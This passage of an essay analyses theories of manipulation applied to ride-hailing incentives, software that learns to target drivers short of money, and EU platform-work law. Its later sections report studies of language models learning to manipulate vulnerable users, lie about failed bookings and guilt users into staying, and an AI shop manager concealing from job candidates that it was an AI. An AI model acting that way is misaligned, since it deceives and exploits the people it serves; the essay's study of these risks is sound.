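In his account, a manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

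In one of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of this to make her anxious, so that he can bully her into visiting his family. Jill's fear about her job may be reasonable, but Jack manipulates her by bringing it into a decision it has nothing to do with.

Noggle judges whether an action is manipulative by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person. Lying also depends on the speaker's beliefs, since someone who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's theory the most significant of this type.

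The theory's main advantage over a list of forbidden techniques is that it can explain why the same technique is manipulative in one case and harmless in another. If you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are appealing to my emotions but not manipulating me. You would be manipulating me if you did it to distract me from a question I had a right to ask. A therapist may use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already thinks is good for her, while someone else could use it to make her act against her own judgement.

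This account also reverses the conclusion about the martinis. The friends who tempt you to drink are manipulating you because they are trying to make you want something they know you should not have. The friends who share the articles are not manipulating you, even though they keep their plan secret, because they are drawing your attention to true and relevant facts. Many people will feel that both groups did something slightly wrong, which suggests that neither account captures everything we mean by manipulation.

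Gillian Brock's counterexample to Noggle is an advertiser who uses emotional images but sincerely believes what they suggest. Noggle replies that such a person is not manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. He adds that sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons. His reply is consistent, but it lets a company avoid the charge of manipulation too easily. If the team that designed the log-off prompt had convinced itself that drivers love round numbers, it would not count as manipulating anyone, however poor its evidence was.

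On Noggle's account, the open offer is not manipulative, because $60 is a real reason to make five more trips and the company doesn't need to pretend that it is. The log-off prompt probably is manipulative. Ana already knows that another trip will bring in about $9. The prompt adds only that this would take her to $90, and if the designers know that this figure doesn't matter to her, they are doing what Jack did, using a true but irrelevant fact to influence a decision. They would not be manipulating her if she had told the app that she wanted to earn $90 a day.

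Whether the personalised offer is manipulative depends on what the company leaves out. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, as when a charity collects donations without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads. Ana loses little by not knowing where her target came from. But Ben would want to know if reaching 55 trips this week is likely to raise next week's target. If the company realises this and stays silent so that he will accept, it manipulates Ben but not Ana, even though it uses the same software on both.

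### Pressure and weakness of will

The idea that manipulation leads people astray does not fit every kind of pressure. Peer pressure is one of the most familiar examples of manipulation, yet a teenager who smokes because his friends keep urging him to may know that smoking is bad for him and understand exactly what his friends want. He has no obvious false belief or inappropriate emotion.

Noggle has since broadened his theory to cover such cases, in a 2025 book and again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. The mistake may be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. The teenager makes an akratic choice because he thinks he should refuse but gives in when the pressure wears him down.

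Ana could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she has promised to have dinner with her sister and thinks she should go home. She knows that $90 is an arbitrary figure. If she sees the prompt and keeps driving against her own judgement, the company may have manipulated her without misleading her. Explaining how the app chose the number would not have helped.

But she might see the message and decide she would rather have the $9. That would be an ordinary change of mind, and the company's records would look the same either way. Her regret the next morning would be some evidence of weakness of will, though people also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly.

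The broader theory has its own problem cases. The teenager may decide that keeping his friends matters more to him than avoiding one cigarette. He is then acting on his own judgement, but his friends still seem to have manipulated him. Noggle could say that they made him overestimate what he would lose by refusing. If they really would have dropped him and he judged that loss correctly, their pressure looks more like a threat.

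### Not caring whether a message gives reasons

Klenk's (2021) account in *(Online) manipulation* covers both pressure and trickery by looking at how the influencer chooses a method. In this account, a manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether the method shows the other person any reason to go along with it. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan very carefully.

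Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but he admits that this view solves a difficult problem. If the target can see the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Manipulation might then not be a distinct kind of influence. Requiring it to be hidden separates it from both cases, because the target cannot properly agree or refuse if she doesn't know what is happening.

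Indifference to reasons can also distinguish manipulation from an ordinary request. Suppose a manager asks an employee to work on Saturday and sighs that otherwise she will have to cancel her daughter's birthday party. He knows she is trying to make him feel guilty, and he agrees. She has not coerced him, since he could have refused without losing anything important. But she has manipulated him, because she did not care whether the party gave him a good reason to give up his weekend, and would have used flattery just as readily if she had thought it would work better. If the party did give him a good reason, and she had mentioned it because of that, she would just have been asking for a favour.

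On Klenk's account, a company's records of why it chose a message can help show whether the message is manipulative. Suppose its staff tried 20 log-off messages and kept the one about the $90 target because more drivers stayed on the road. If nobody asked whether the message helped drivers decide, the account implies that it is manipulative. The company could defend itself by showing that it had dropped effective messages because drivers found them unhelpful. Lyft might have a defence of this sort, since it decided not to use the message about losses even though it worked better in a test, but that depends on why Lyft made the decision.

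The open offer probably passes. The company wants more trips and may not care much about Ana's welfare, but a bonus can influence her only if she knows about it and thinks it worth having, so a company that relies on bonuses has to tell drivers about a real reason. The personalised offer also gives Ben a real reason, the $60, but the company may not care that he lacks information he would need to judge the offer properly.

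Klenk's account faces a problem if one of the 20 messages is an accurate notice that a nearby concert ends at half past nine. The company keeps the notice only because it works. But it gives Ana just the information she needs, so it seems strange to say that it manipulates her, especially when the same words from a helpful colleague would not. A defender can reply that the company's conduct is at fault even when the result happens to be good, because the company would replace the notice tomorrow if a useless message worked better. This is a persuasive criticism of how the company chooses messages, but it is less clear why Ana should complain about this one.

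### Leaving room to reflect

Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. That suits a phone app, because a company can adjust the wording, colour and timing of the same offer separately. The definition also explains why information that helps people decide, such as a nutrition label, is usually acceptable.

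The word "sufficiently" is the difficult part of Sunstein's definition. Susser and colleagues point out that he would allow hidden manipulation in an extreme case, such as rescuing a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were justified in deceiving the kidnapper, they seem to have engaged his reflection as much as they needed to, so by the definition they did not manipulate him at all. Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" refers to what people normally owe each other, and that an emergency can justify giving someone less. He would then need to say what an employer or platform normally owes its workers, which is much of what the dispute is about.

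According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his 2025 book on manipulation he doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition is enough. He applies the idea to nudges, AI and "sludge" (deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something).

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why leaving room for reflection matters. One is respect, since manipulation insults people's dignity and takes decisions away from them. The other is welfare, since people tend to know more about their own lives than outsiders do and so are likely to choose better for themselves. The welfare argument fits the log-off prompt well. The app records that Ana has earned $81, but she knows how tired she is and who is waiting for her at home.

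The open offer gives her a week to think about such things. The personalised offer gives her the same time but less information. She is expected to answer the log-off prompt immediately, after hours of driving, and one button is brighter than the other. But the prompt is a question, and a question can make people reflect, as "Do you really want to delete this file?" can. A better version would show that she has earned $81 in four and a half hours and that another trip would take about half an hour and pay about $9, with buttons that look alike. If many fewer drivers carried on after seeing this version, much of the original's effect probably came from something other than the information in it.

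### Where the verdicts differ

| What makes an influence manipulative | Open offer | Personalised offer | Log-off prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | No | Yes, if drivers reasonably expect the same target for everyone | No, though it is a close case |
| It leads the person into a mistake | No | For Ben, if the company knowingly omits something he needs to know | Yes, if the designers know that $90 means nothing to Ana or if she acts against her own judgement |
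| The influencer does not care whether it gives reasons | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if the company chose it only because it works |
| It leaves too little room for reflection | No | Slightly | To some extent |

The open offer is not manipulative on any of the four accounts, so an incentive can work very well without being manipulative. The accounts differ most on the log-off prompt. Noggle's account handles it best because it identifies what the prompt adds to what Ana already knew, namely a target unrelated to her plans or her pay. The hiddenness account misses this because Ana can see the target. Klenk's account explains how such a message could end up in the app, but on that account the concert notice would be manipulative for the same reason.

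Even if the prompt is manipulative, it may not be a serious wrong. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics who say technology reduces people's autonomy need evidence that it does. Ana loses half an hour she had meant to spend at home, and the company pays her the usual rate for it. The loss is small if it happens on one Thursday, but it grows if it happens every night.

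Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it is enough to find the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem, without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. In the log-off prompt, the feature is the made-up target, which the company could remove without taking anything useful from drivers. In the personalised offer, it is the company's silence about how it sets the targets.

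### Exploitation and the pull of points

A company can treat workers badly without manipulating them. In *More than just a game*, Kim and Werbach (2016) ask whether gamification takes unfair advantage of workers, infringes their autonomy, harms anyone or damages the players' character. They discuss manipulation as a threat to autonomy, and exploitation as a way of taking unfair advantage. This sense of exploitation is narrower than Marx's, since a company can profit from someone's work without taking unfair advantage of her.

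A company can exploit workers without manipulating them. Suppose a warehouse cancels a planned raise of $1 an hour and introduces badges instead. Managers openly say that the badges are worth nothing. Workers find them fun, output rises by 10%, and the company keeps all the gains. It has hidden nothing and caused no false beliefs, but the workers could reasonably say that it is taking unfair advantage of them. Conversely, an app that tricked Ana into accepting a trip that paid her far more than usual would manipulate her without exploiting her.

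The American Marketing Association's *Gamification Is Manipulative. Is It Ethical?* reports that Kim also worries about "bullshitification", his word for people becoming so attached to points, badges and leaderboards that they lose sight of what makes the activity worthwhile. His remedy is to give players more time to think about and understand the aim of the game. A target that drivers see on Monday morning gives them much more time for this than one that appears when they try to log off.

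Time to think may not help if the game has changed what a person thinks about. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a European holiday with two friends, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

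What Nguyen calls value capture happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters an environment that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and the simple versions take over her practical reasoning. A number is easier to think about than what makes a holiday good, and easier to defend to other people. Nguyen argues that people lose by this because they stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and take them "off the rack" instead.

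This can happen without anyone hiding anything. John and Shelley knew what a step count was, and the company that made their Fitbits did not need to mislead them or try to spoil their holiday. An app could therefore change what its users care about without counting as manipulative under the tests of hiddenness and trickery. A driver whose values it had captured would sincerely say that she was doing what she wanted.

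A driver can chase a number without losing sight of her own goals. One of Cameron's drivers spent two months raising his rating by a tenth of a point for fun. Whether this was value capture depends on what he would do when the rating conflicted with the good driving it was meant to measure. If he would refuse a drunk passenger's demand to drive faster and accept the bad review, he still cares about driving well and is only treating the rating as a game.

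Other drivers kept their own ledgers and refused to judge a good day by the app's numbers. The forum user who felt uneasy about taking Quests that were not worth the work was in between, because he kept chasing the targets but could see that they were a poor guide to what he wanted. Nobody has measured how common these responses are, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

Value capture also changes which of the three offers looks most worrying. The $90 target is gone by Friday, so Ana has little time to start caring about it. The open offer lasts a week, and she wants the 50 trips mainly because they pay $60. But if Ben's personal target rises from 55 to 60 and then to 65, he may come to think of 65 trips as a normal week and feel lazy when he does 50, even in weeks without a bonus. Status tiers could have a stronger effect, because a driver has to keep earning the same title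 for years. She might turn down a better-paid job elsewhere to keep Diamond status, and she might not change her mind even if the company fully explained how it awards it.

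## Whether software can manipulate without anyone intending it

Ben could come to feel lazy for doing only 50 trips without anyone at the company planning it. Software that raises his target whenever a higher one leads to more trips could have that effect while the managers think they are just matching bonuses to drivers. Most definitions of manipulation fit such a case badly because they refer to what the manipulator is trying to do. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional. Noggle's test depends on the influencer's own ideals, and a program that has learned only which message raises the number of trips has none. Klenk's test of indifference fits this kind of case better.

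### How software could come to press drivers who need money

Suppose a company uses software to choose what drivers see when they tap the button to go offline. A copywriter has supplied three messages. One states what the driver has earned that day, one is the log-off prompt, which sets a target just above her earnings, and one asks, "Can you afford to stop now?" The software has a record of each driver's past trips but no information about her savings, debts or rent.

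At first the software sends the messages at random, and sometimes sends none for comparison. It scores each message by adding $15 for every extra trip the message causes and subtracting $30 for every driver it prompts to switch off the app's messages. After that it sends each type of driver the message that scores best with that type. The drivers in the trip records happen to fall into two types. Steady drivers work about the same amount every week, while late-month drivers work far more in the last days of each month, often because the rent is due.

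| Message | Score per 100 steady drivers | Score per 100 late-month drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings so far | 4 extra trips, nobody switches off: $60 | 4 extra trips, nobody switches off: $60 |
| Target just above earnings | 10 extra trips, 1 switches off: $120 | 12 extra trips, 1 switches off: $150 |
| "Can you afford to stop now?" | 8 extra trips, 6 switch off: −$60 | 30 extra trips, 6 switch off: $270 |

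So the software shows steady drivers the target and asks late-month drivers whether they can afford to stop.

The question works so well on late-month drivers because more of them are short of money. Suppose it produces 38 extra trips per 100 drivers who are short of money and 6 per 100 who are not. If three-quarters of late-month drivers are short of money, the question produces an average of 30 extra trips per 100 of them. If one in sixteen steady drivers is short of money, the average for that group is 8. The software records only these averages, yet it sends the most pressing message mostly to people who are short of money.

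Nobody chose this result. The copywriter may have meant the question as a friendly reminder, and the managers asked only for more trips at a reasonable cost. The result also depends on sending different messages to different drivers. If a fifth of drivers are late-month drivers, sending everyone the target scores $126 per 100 drivers, and sending everyone the question scores $6. Choosing the message by driver type raises the total to $150.

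The personalised offer could go wrong in a similar way if drivers make extra trips even when they miss their target. Suppose Ana would normally make 45 trips, the software gives her a target of 55, and she gets to 53. The company gains eight trips worth $120 and pays no bonus. If her target had been 50 and she had reached it, the company would have gained five trips worth $75 and paid her $60, leaving it $15. Software that maximises the value of extra trips minus cost may therefore learn to set targets that drivers try for and narrowly miss, although no manager wants Ana to fail. The open offer makes this harder because it sets one target for the whole city, which cannot be tailored to each driver's misjudgements.

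### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four factors that definitions of manipulation draw on, without settling on one definition, and considers how one could measure each factor in software.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system gets in training. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what the system decides, what its decisions affect and what the reward depends on. If a path runs from the decision through a driver's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence her state of mind. The log-off software has such a path, from the question through her worry about money to another trip. But an accurate notice about a nearby concert has a path of the same shape, which runs through her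 knowledge of the concert instead. Researchers can't use the diagram to tell manipulation from useful information unless they already know which states of mind to treat differently.

A system may also never act on an incentive, for example because it has too little data to discover what works, which is one reason to consider intent as well. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects its objective, without claiming that it has a mind. They review a definition by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. By this definition, the log-off software intends the driver's extra trips, which meet all four conditions, but not her worry, which it neither observes nor predicts.

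Engineers can check this easily when the software is a table of averages. A large neural network's model of drivers is much harder to read, and researchers disagree on how to establish intent in such a network. One practical test is to change the situation. If the company deletes the question about money and the software then finds another alarming message for the same drivers, the behaviour is systematic rather than an accident of one week's data.

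Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. Asking drivers in a survey "Did the app use your money worries to keep you driving?" may prompt them to say yes, so a better measure might be whether they can predict the software's behaviour. Researchers could describe two drivers and ask which one will get the app's message about money. If hardly anyone can tell, the targeting is covert even though everyone can read the message. A driver could also know about the message but not the targeting, or about the targeting but not how the software was trained, and it remains unclear how much she has to understand before the influence stops being covert.

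To measure harm, one can ask whether a person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted. A company can test this by withholding the messages from a random group of drivers and comparing the groups' accidents, sleep and earnings after costs. The comparison gives an average, which may hide serious harm to a few people, and somebody still has to judge whether $9 was worth half an hour of Ana's evening. Measuring harm is much harder for outside researchers because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, companies have no obvious reason to give them access, and studying a live system often breaches its terms of use. Fake accounts, which researchers use to test recommendation systems, would be of little help because a fake driver cannot complete a trip.

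So the log-off software has an incentive to worry drivers, covertly chooses which ones to worry and probably harms some of them, but it intends only that they make trips. Whether it manipulates them depends on whether manipulation requires intending the means as well as the end. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it does not, even for people, who can manipulate just by having an aim and being reckless about how they achieve it. Ignoring intent altogether would go too far, because software that sent the question once, while trying messages at random, would then count as manipulative.

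### When the influence changes what people want

Harm is even harder to judge if the influence changes the preferences a person uses to judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates each exposure at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist.

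Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. The total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final preferences. If he rates each exposure as it happens, he dislikes only the first, and the total is +100. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

A rising bonus target could affect Ben similarly. He might resent it in January but say in a company survey in March that he is proud of reaching it. People who defend the target because Ben later endorses it are judging it by his final preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that this standard gives a system carte blanche, because it ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced him.

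Dismissing everything people come to endorse would also be a mistake. A new driver who is afraid of motorways may be glad a year later that an instructor made her practise on them, and her ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics alone may not distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome. Relying only on original preferences also causes problems. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wishes would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

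A person's later approval is therefore some evidence that an influence was acceptable, but the evidence is much stronger if they also wanted the change beforehand or still approve after learning how it came about. The company could ask Ben in January how much he wants to work in March and compare his answer with what he says once he knows how the software set his targets.

There is some evidence that users' approval can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, an Anthropic AI model. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, but above average when the user's picture of reality had. This is probably because people who act on bad advice often notice the results,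 while people with a false belief don't know they have one. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they do not show which reply people liked.

### What language models learn when they need approval

The log-off software could use only the copywriter's three messages, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write its own. Training may therefore lead it to tactics that nobody supplied.

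*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an early demonstration. The researchers trained small language models using simulated users' approval as the reward. Some of these users asked for help with personal problems, and only 2% would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it had no information marking those users as gullible, much as the log-off software needed no record of drivers' debts. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

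Commercial goals can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win sales, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences. Deception and other harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Many of these increases were from a low level. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches, for example, rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to about 14. On a platform that sends a million messages a day, that increase would still mean about 5,000 more misleading messages a day.

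Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when the model had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal.

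Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and actions about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, so much of the model's influence may have come from ordinary argument. A manager therefore cannot tell from results alone how a system gets them, because a version that manipulates three times as often may produce the same figures.

The closest parallel to the log-off prompt comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend to talk to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. In 37% of cases the app used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed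 out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. An outside audit cannot show whether a company wrote such replies deliberately or training for engagement produced them. But the experiments show that a message can keep people using an app without making them like it more, so extra trips after a log-off prompt are poor evidence that drivers welcomed it.

### AI agents as managers

Some AI agents now manage people directly. Andon Labs put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, who are formally employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When the company's café needed a barista, the agent managing it advertised the job, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

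*We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that the AI manager Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosing this would hurt its chances of hiring them. This is the closest case to manipulation without human intent in a real workplace. Luna withheld a fact that candidates would want to know when deciding whether to take the job, because of how it expected them to react, and on the available account the choice was Luna's.

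In August 2026 a worker whom Luna managed was fired after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) called the firing an early glimpse of what an AI boss could look like. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna first had to be reminded of its own lateness policy. Nothing about the dismissal appears manipulative. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and that humans reviewed its recommendation before acting on it.

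Other arrangements may offer workers less protection. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform that lets AI agents hire people for individual tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol for recruiting and paying people for such work or for checking what they have done.

Agents of this kind would also be harder to audit than the log-off software. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a "Manager Agent" whose work would include assigning tasks according to workers' skills and availability and tracking their progress. Such an agent could write each worker a different message every time. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper cites Willis's warning that companies with highly personalised advertising may produce too many versions of an ad to monitor, or even to recover later. Anyone investigating a complaint about an agent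 that writes to thousands of workers would face the same problem.

### Changing what the software is rewarded for

The simplest remedy in the log-off example is to make the software send every driver the same message. It would then send everyone the target message, and the company would give up $24 per 100 drivers. But if more than 60% were late-month drivers, the question about money would score best overall, and everyone would get that instead. Deleting the end-of-month pattern from the data is less reliable, because the software may find another sign of the same need, such as unusually long shifts.

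A more precise remedy is to give the software no credit for effects that work through a person's weaknesses. Researchers have proposed training systems as if their outputs could not change certain parts of a person's state, such as moods or beliefs. The company could approximate this by using the plain statement of earnings as a benchmark. That message produces 4 extra trips per 100 drivers, so the software would get credit for only 4 extra trips whichever message it sent. The question would then score −$120, the target $30 and the plain statement $60, so every driver would see the plain statement. This protects drivers better but costs the company $90 per 100 drivers compared with free choice. Some of the lost trips would be ones drivers were glad to make, because a few people like having a target. The benchmark would also have to change with the facts, because the software should get credit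 for trips that result from informing drivers about a concert, for example.

Judging messages by their effects over a longer period might reduce manipulation, because manipulation can drive people away. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, the tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to leave the app for good. Software that counted next year's trips when choosing messages might therefore avoid such tactics. But a driver who owes money on a car lease cannot easily leave, so this would protect her less than drivers who can. A longer period also gives a system time to gain from changing people's preferences, as it did with Bob.

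Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. Bob's original self would reject a policy that showed him conspiracy theories, but his later self would reject any policy that showed him fewer of them than he would see without the system. In cases like his, the only policy left may be to do nothing. A company could accept that for log-off messages, since drivers can stop without seeing one, but hardly for trip assignments, because every assignment affects drivers somehow.

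Filtering out bad behaviour during training has mixed results. In one of Williams and colleagues' tests, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. After the researchers removed conversations that another AI model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of making the booking. A ban on asking drivers about money might likewise lead to a subtler message that still plays on their worries about money.

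Another approach is to warn the person. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that points out manipulation during a conversation. Such a warning makes the influence less covert but leaves the software's incentive in place. Rewarding the software for helping drivers keep to limits they chose in advance would change that incentive, but the company would have to accept fewer trips whenever drivers wanted to go home.

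### Who is responsible for the means

Carroll and colleagues stress that a system's intent, however defined, does not relieve its designers of responsibility. There is some evidence that people behave worse when they can leave the means to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people instructed machines to do tasks where cheating paid. They requested more cheating when they could set a general goal than when they had to say precisely what to do. Over 80% cheated when setting goals, and fewer when writing rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. A manager who would be ashamed to ask a driver whether she can afford to stop may be comfortable setting software a goal of more evening trips.

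*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to an AI system on the basis of what its designers or users wanted, the product's purpose, or the effects people could have foreseen, as in negligence. Foreseeability suits the log-off software best. In the first week, the managers may not know that the question works mainly on drivers who are short of money. After a month, the company's own records show that late-month drivers get the question and why it works so well on them. If the managers see this and keep the question, they have adopted the tactic. If they never check, they are at least careless, because software that tries whatever raises trips will predictably find methods they would not have approved.

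More than one person can be at fault. The engineers wrote an objective that counts a $30 loss to the company when a driver switches off messages but no loss for the evening she gives up. The managers approved that objective, and the copywriter wrote the question. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that long chains of this kind, from a user to an agent to the person it hires, diffuse responsibility. Human review can prevent this for rare and serious decisions, as it did when people checked Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker. Nobody can review each of the thousands of log-off messages sent every night, but a named manager can approve the objective and the list of messages, and check each month which drivers received which.

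A driver can object to what an app does before anyone has worked out how to divide the blame. If the app keeps showing Ana a message that asks whether she can afford to stop, because she drives more when her rent is due, she has good reason to demand that the company remove the message, even if nobody there thought of the idea.

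## Where the law draws the line

Whether Ana could force the company to remove that message depends on where she drives and whether the law treats her as an employee. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website, and it includes a chapter on algorithmic management. Governments must pass their own laws to put a directive into effect, so drivers generally have no claim under it against a private company until their country has done so.

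EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Directive, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had listed three of the four countries the day before, leaving out Lithuania. They say about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

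On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Article 26 bars governments from using the Directive as a reason to lower protection, but they could give other reasons.

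### What Ben could find out

Suppose Ana and Ben drive in one of the four countries, and its law follows the Directive closely. Under Article 9, the company must tell them which kinds of decision its software makes, what data the software uses and how much the main factors count. It must also explain how a driver's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions. Drivers get a short version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request the full details.

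This is the information the personalised offer leaves out, but the company can put it in a document Ben receives on his first day. Article 9 does not require the app to repeat it next to the offer, where it would help him most.

Ben could also ask the company to explain his own target. Article 11 gives drivers a right to an explanation of "any decision taken or supported by an automated decision-making system". Article 2 defines such systems as ones used for decisions that "significantly affect" people, including decisions about their earnings. Ben's target seems to qualify, since the Directive names earnings explicitly and the $60 bonus would add 13% to the $450 he nets from 50 trips, though the company might argue that a bonus he is free to ignore does not significantly affect him. Under recital 49, part of the Directive's introductory explanation, the right extends to "the lack of a decision",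 so Ben could also ask why he did not get the 50-trip target.

Self-employed drivers may not have this right, however, because Article 11 does not apply to people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

### What Ben could change

An explanation is only the weakest of the Directive's remedies. The stronger ones are mostly for decisions that take something away from a driver.

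| What the Directive requires | If the company closes Ben's account | If it refuses to pay for work he has done | If it sets his target at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human being takes the decision (Article 10(5)) | Yes | Only if the damage is equivalent | No |
| Written reasons without his asking (Article 11(1)) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An explanation if he asks (Article 11(1)) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
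| A reply within two weeks if he requests a review (Article 11(2)) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Correction or compensation (Article 11(3)) | If the decision infringed his rights | If the decision infringed his rights | Hardly ever, because he has no right to a particular target |

The two-week limit works much better for a closed account than for a weekly bonus. If Ben requests a review on Monday and the bonus period ends that Sunday, the company can reply as late as eight days after the period ends, when it may already have given him two more targets. Even a prompt reply could just confirm that the software chose 55 because he usually makes 50 trips. The company would have explained its decision properly and could leave the target unchanged.

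Article 10 also requires companies to evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. A driver with weekly targets could receive 104 of them between evaluations. The company must change the system if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, but a target that rises with a driver's effort may involve neither.

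The Directive may help Ben more by putting him in touch with other drivers. Article 20 requires companies to provide a way for people on the platform to communicate without the company monitoring them, so Ben and Ana could compare targets. Workers' representatives also get detailed information about the systems before the company introduces them, and governments must, under Article 25, encourage collective bargaining. A union could negotiate one target for everyone, which Ben cannot get through a review.

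These provisions of the Directive largely reflect the concern with dependence and domination. They give workers ways to question a company's power but little control over its final decisions.

### Consent, psychological data and undue pressure

Recital 39 is also close to the republican view of consent. Because platforms have so much more power than the people who work through them, a worker's agreement to the use of personal data "cannot be assumed to be freely given", so companies should not rely on it. If Ben ticked a box when he joined, that would not justify using his trip record to set targets, though the company might have another legal ground for doing so. The recital concerns his agreement to the use of his data and does not address whether he validly agreed to drive five more trips.

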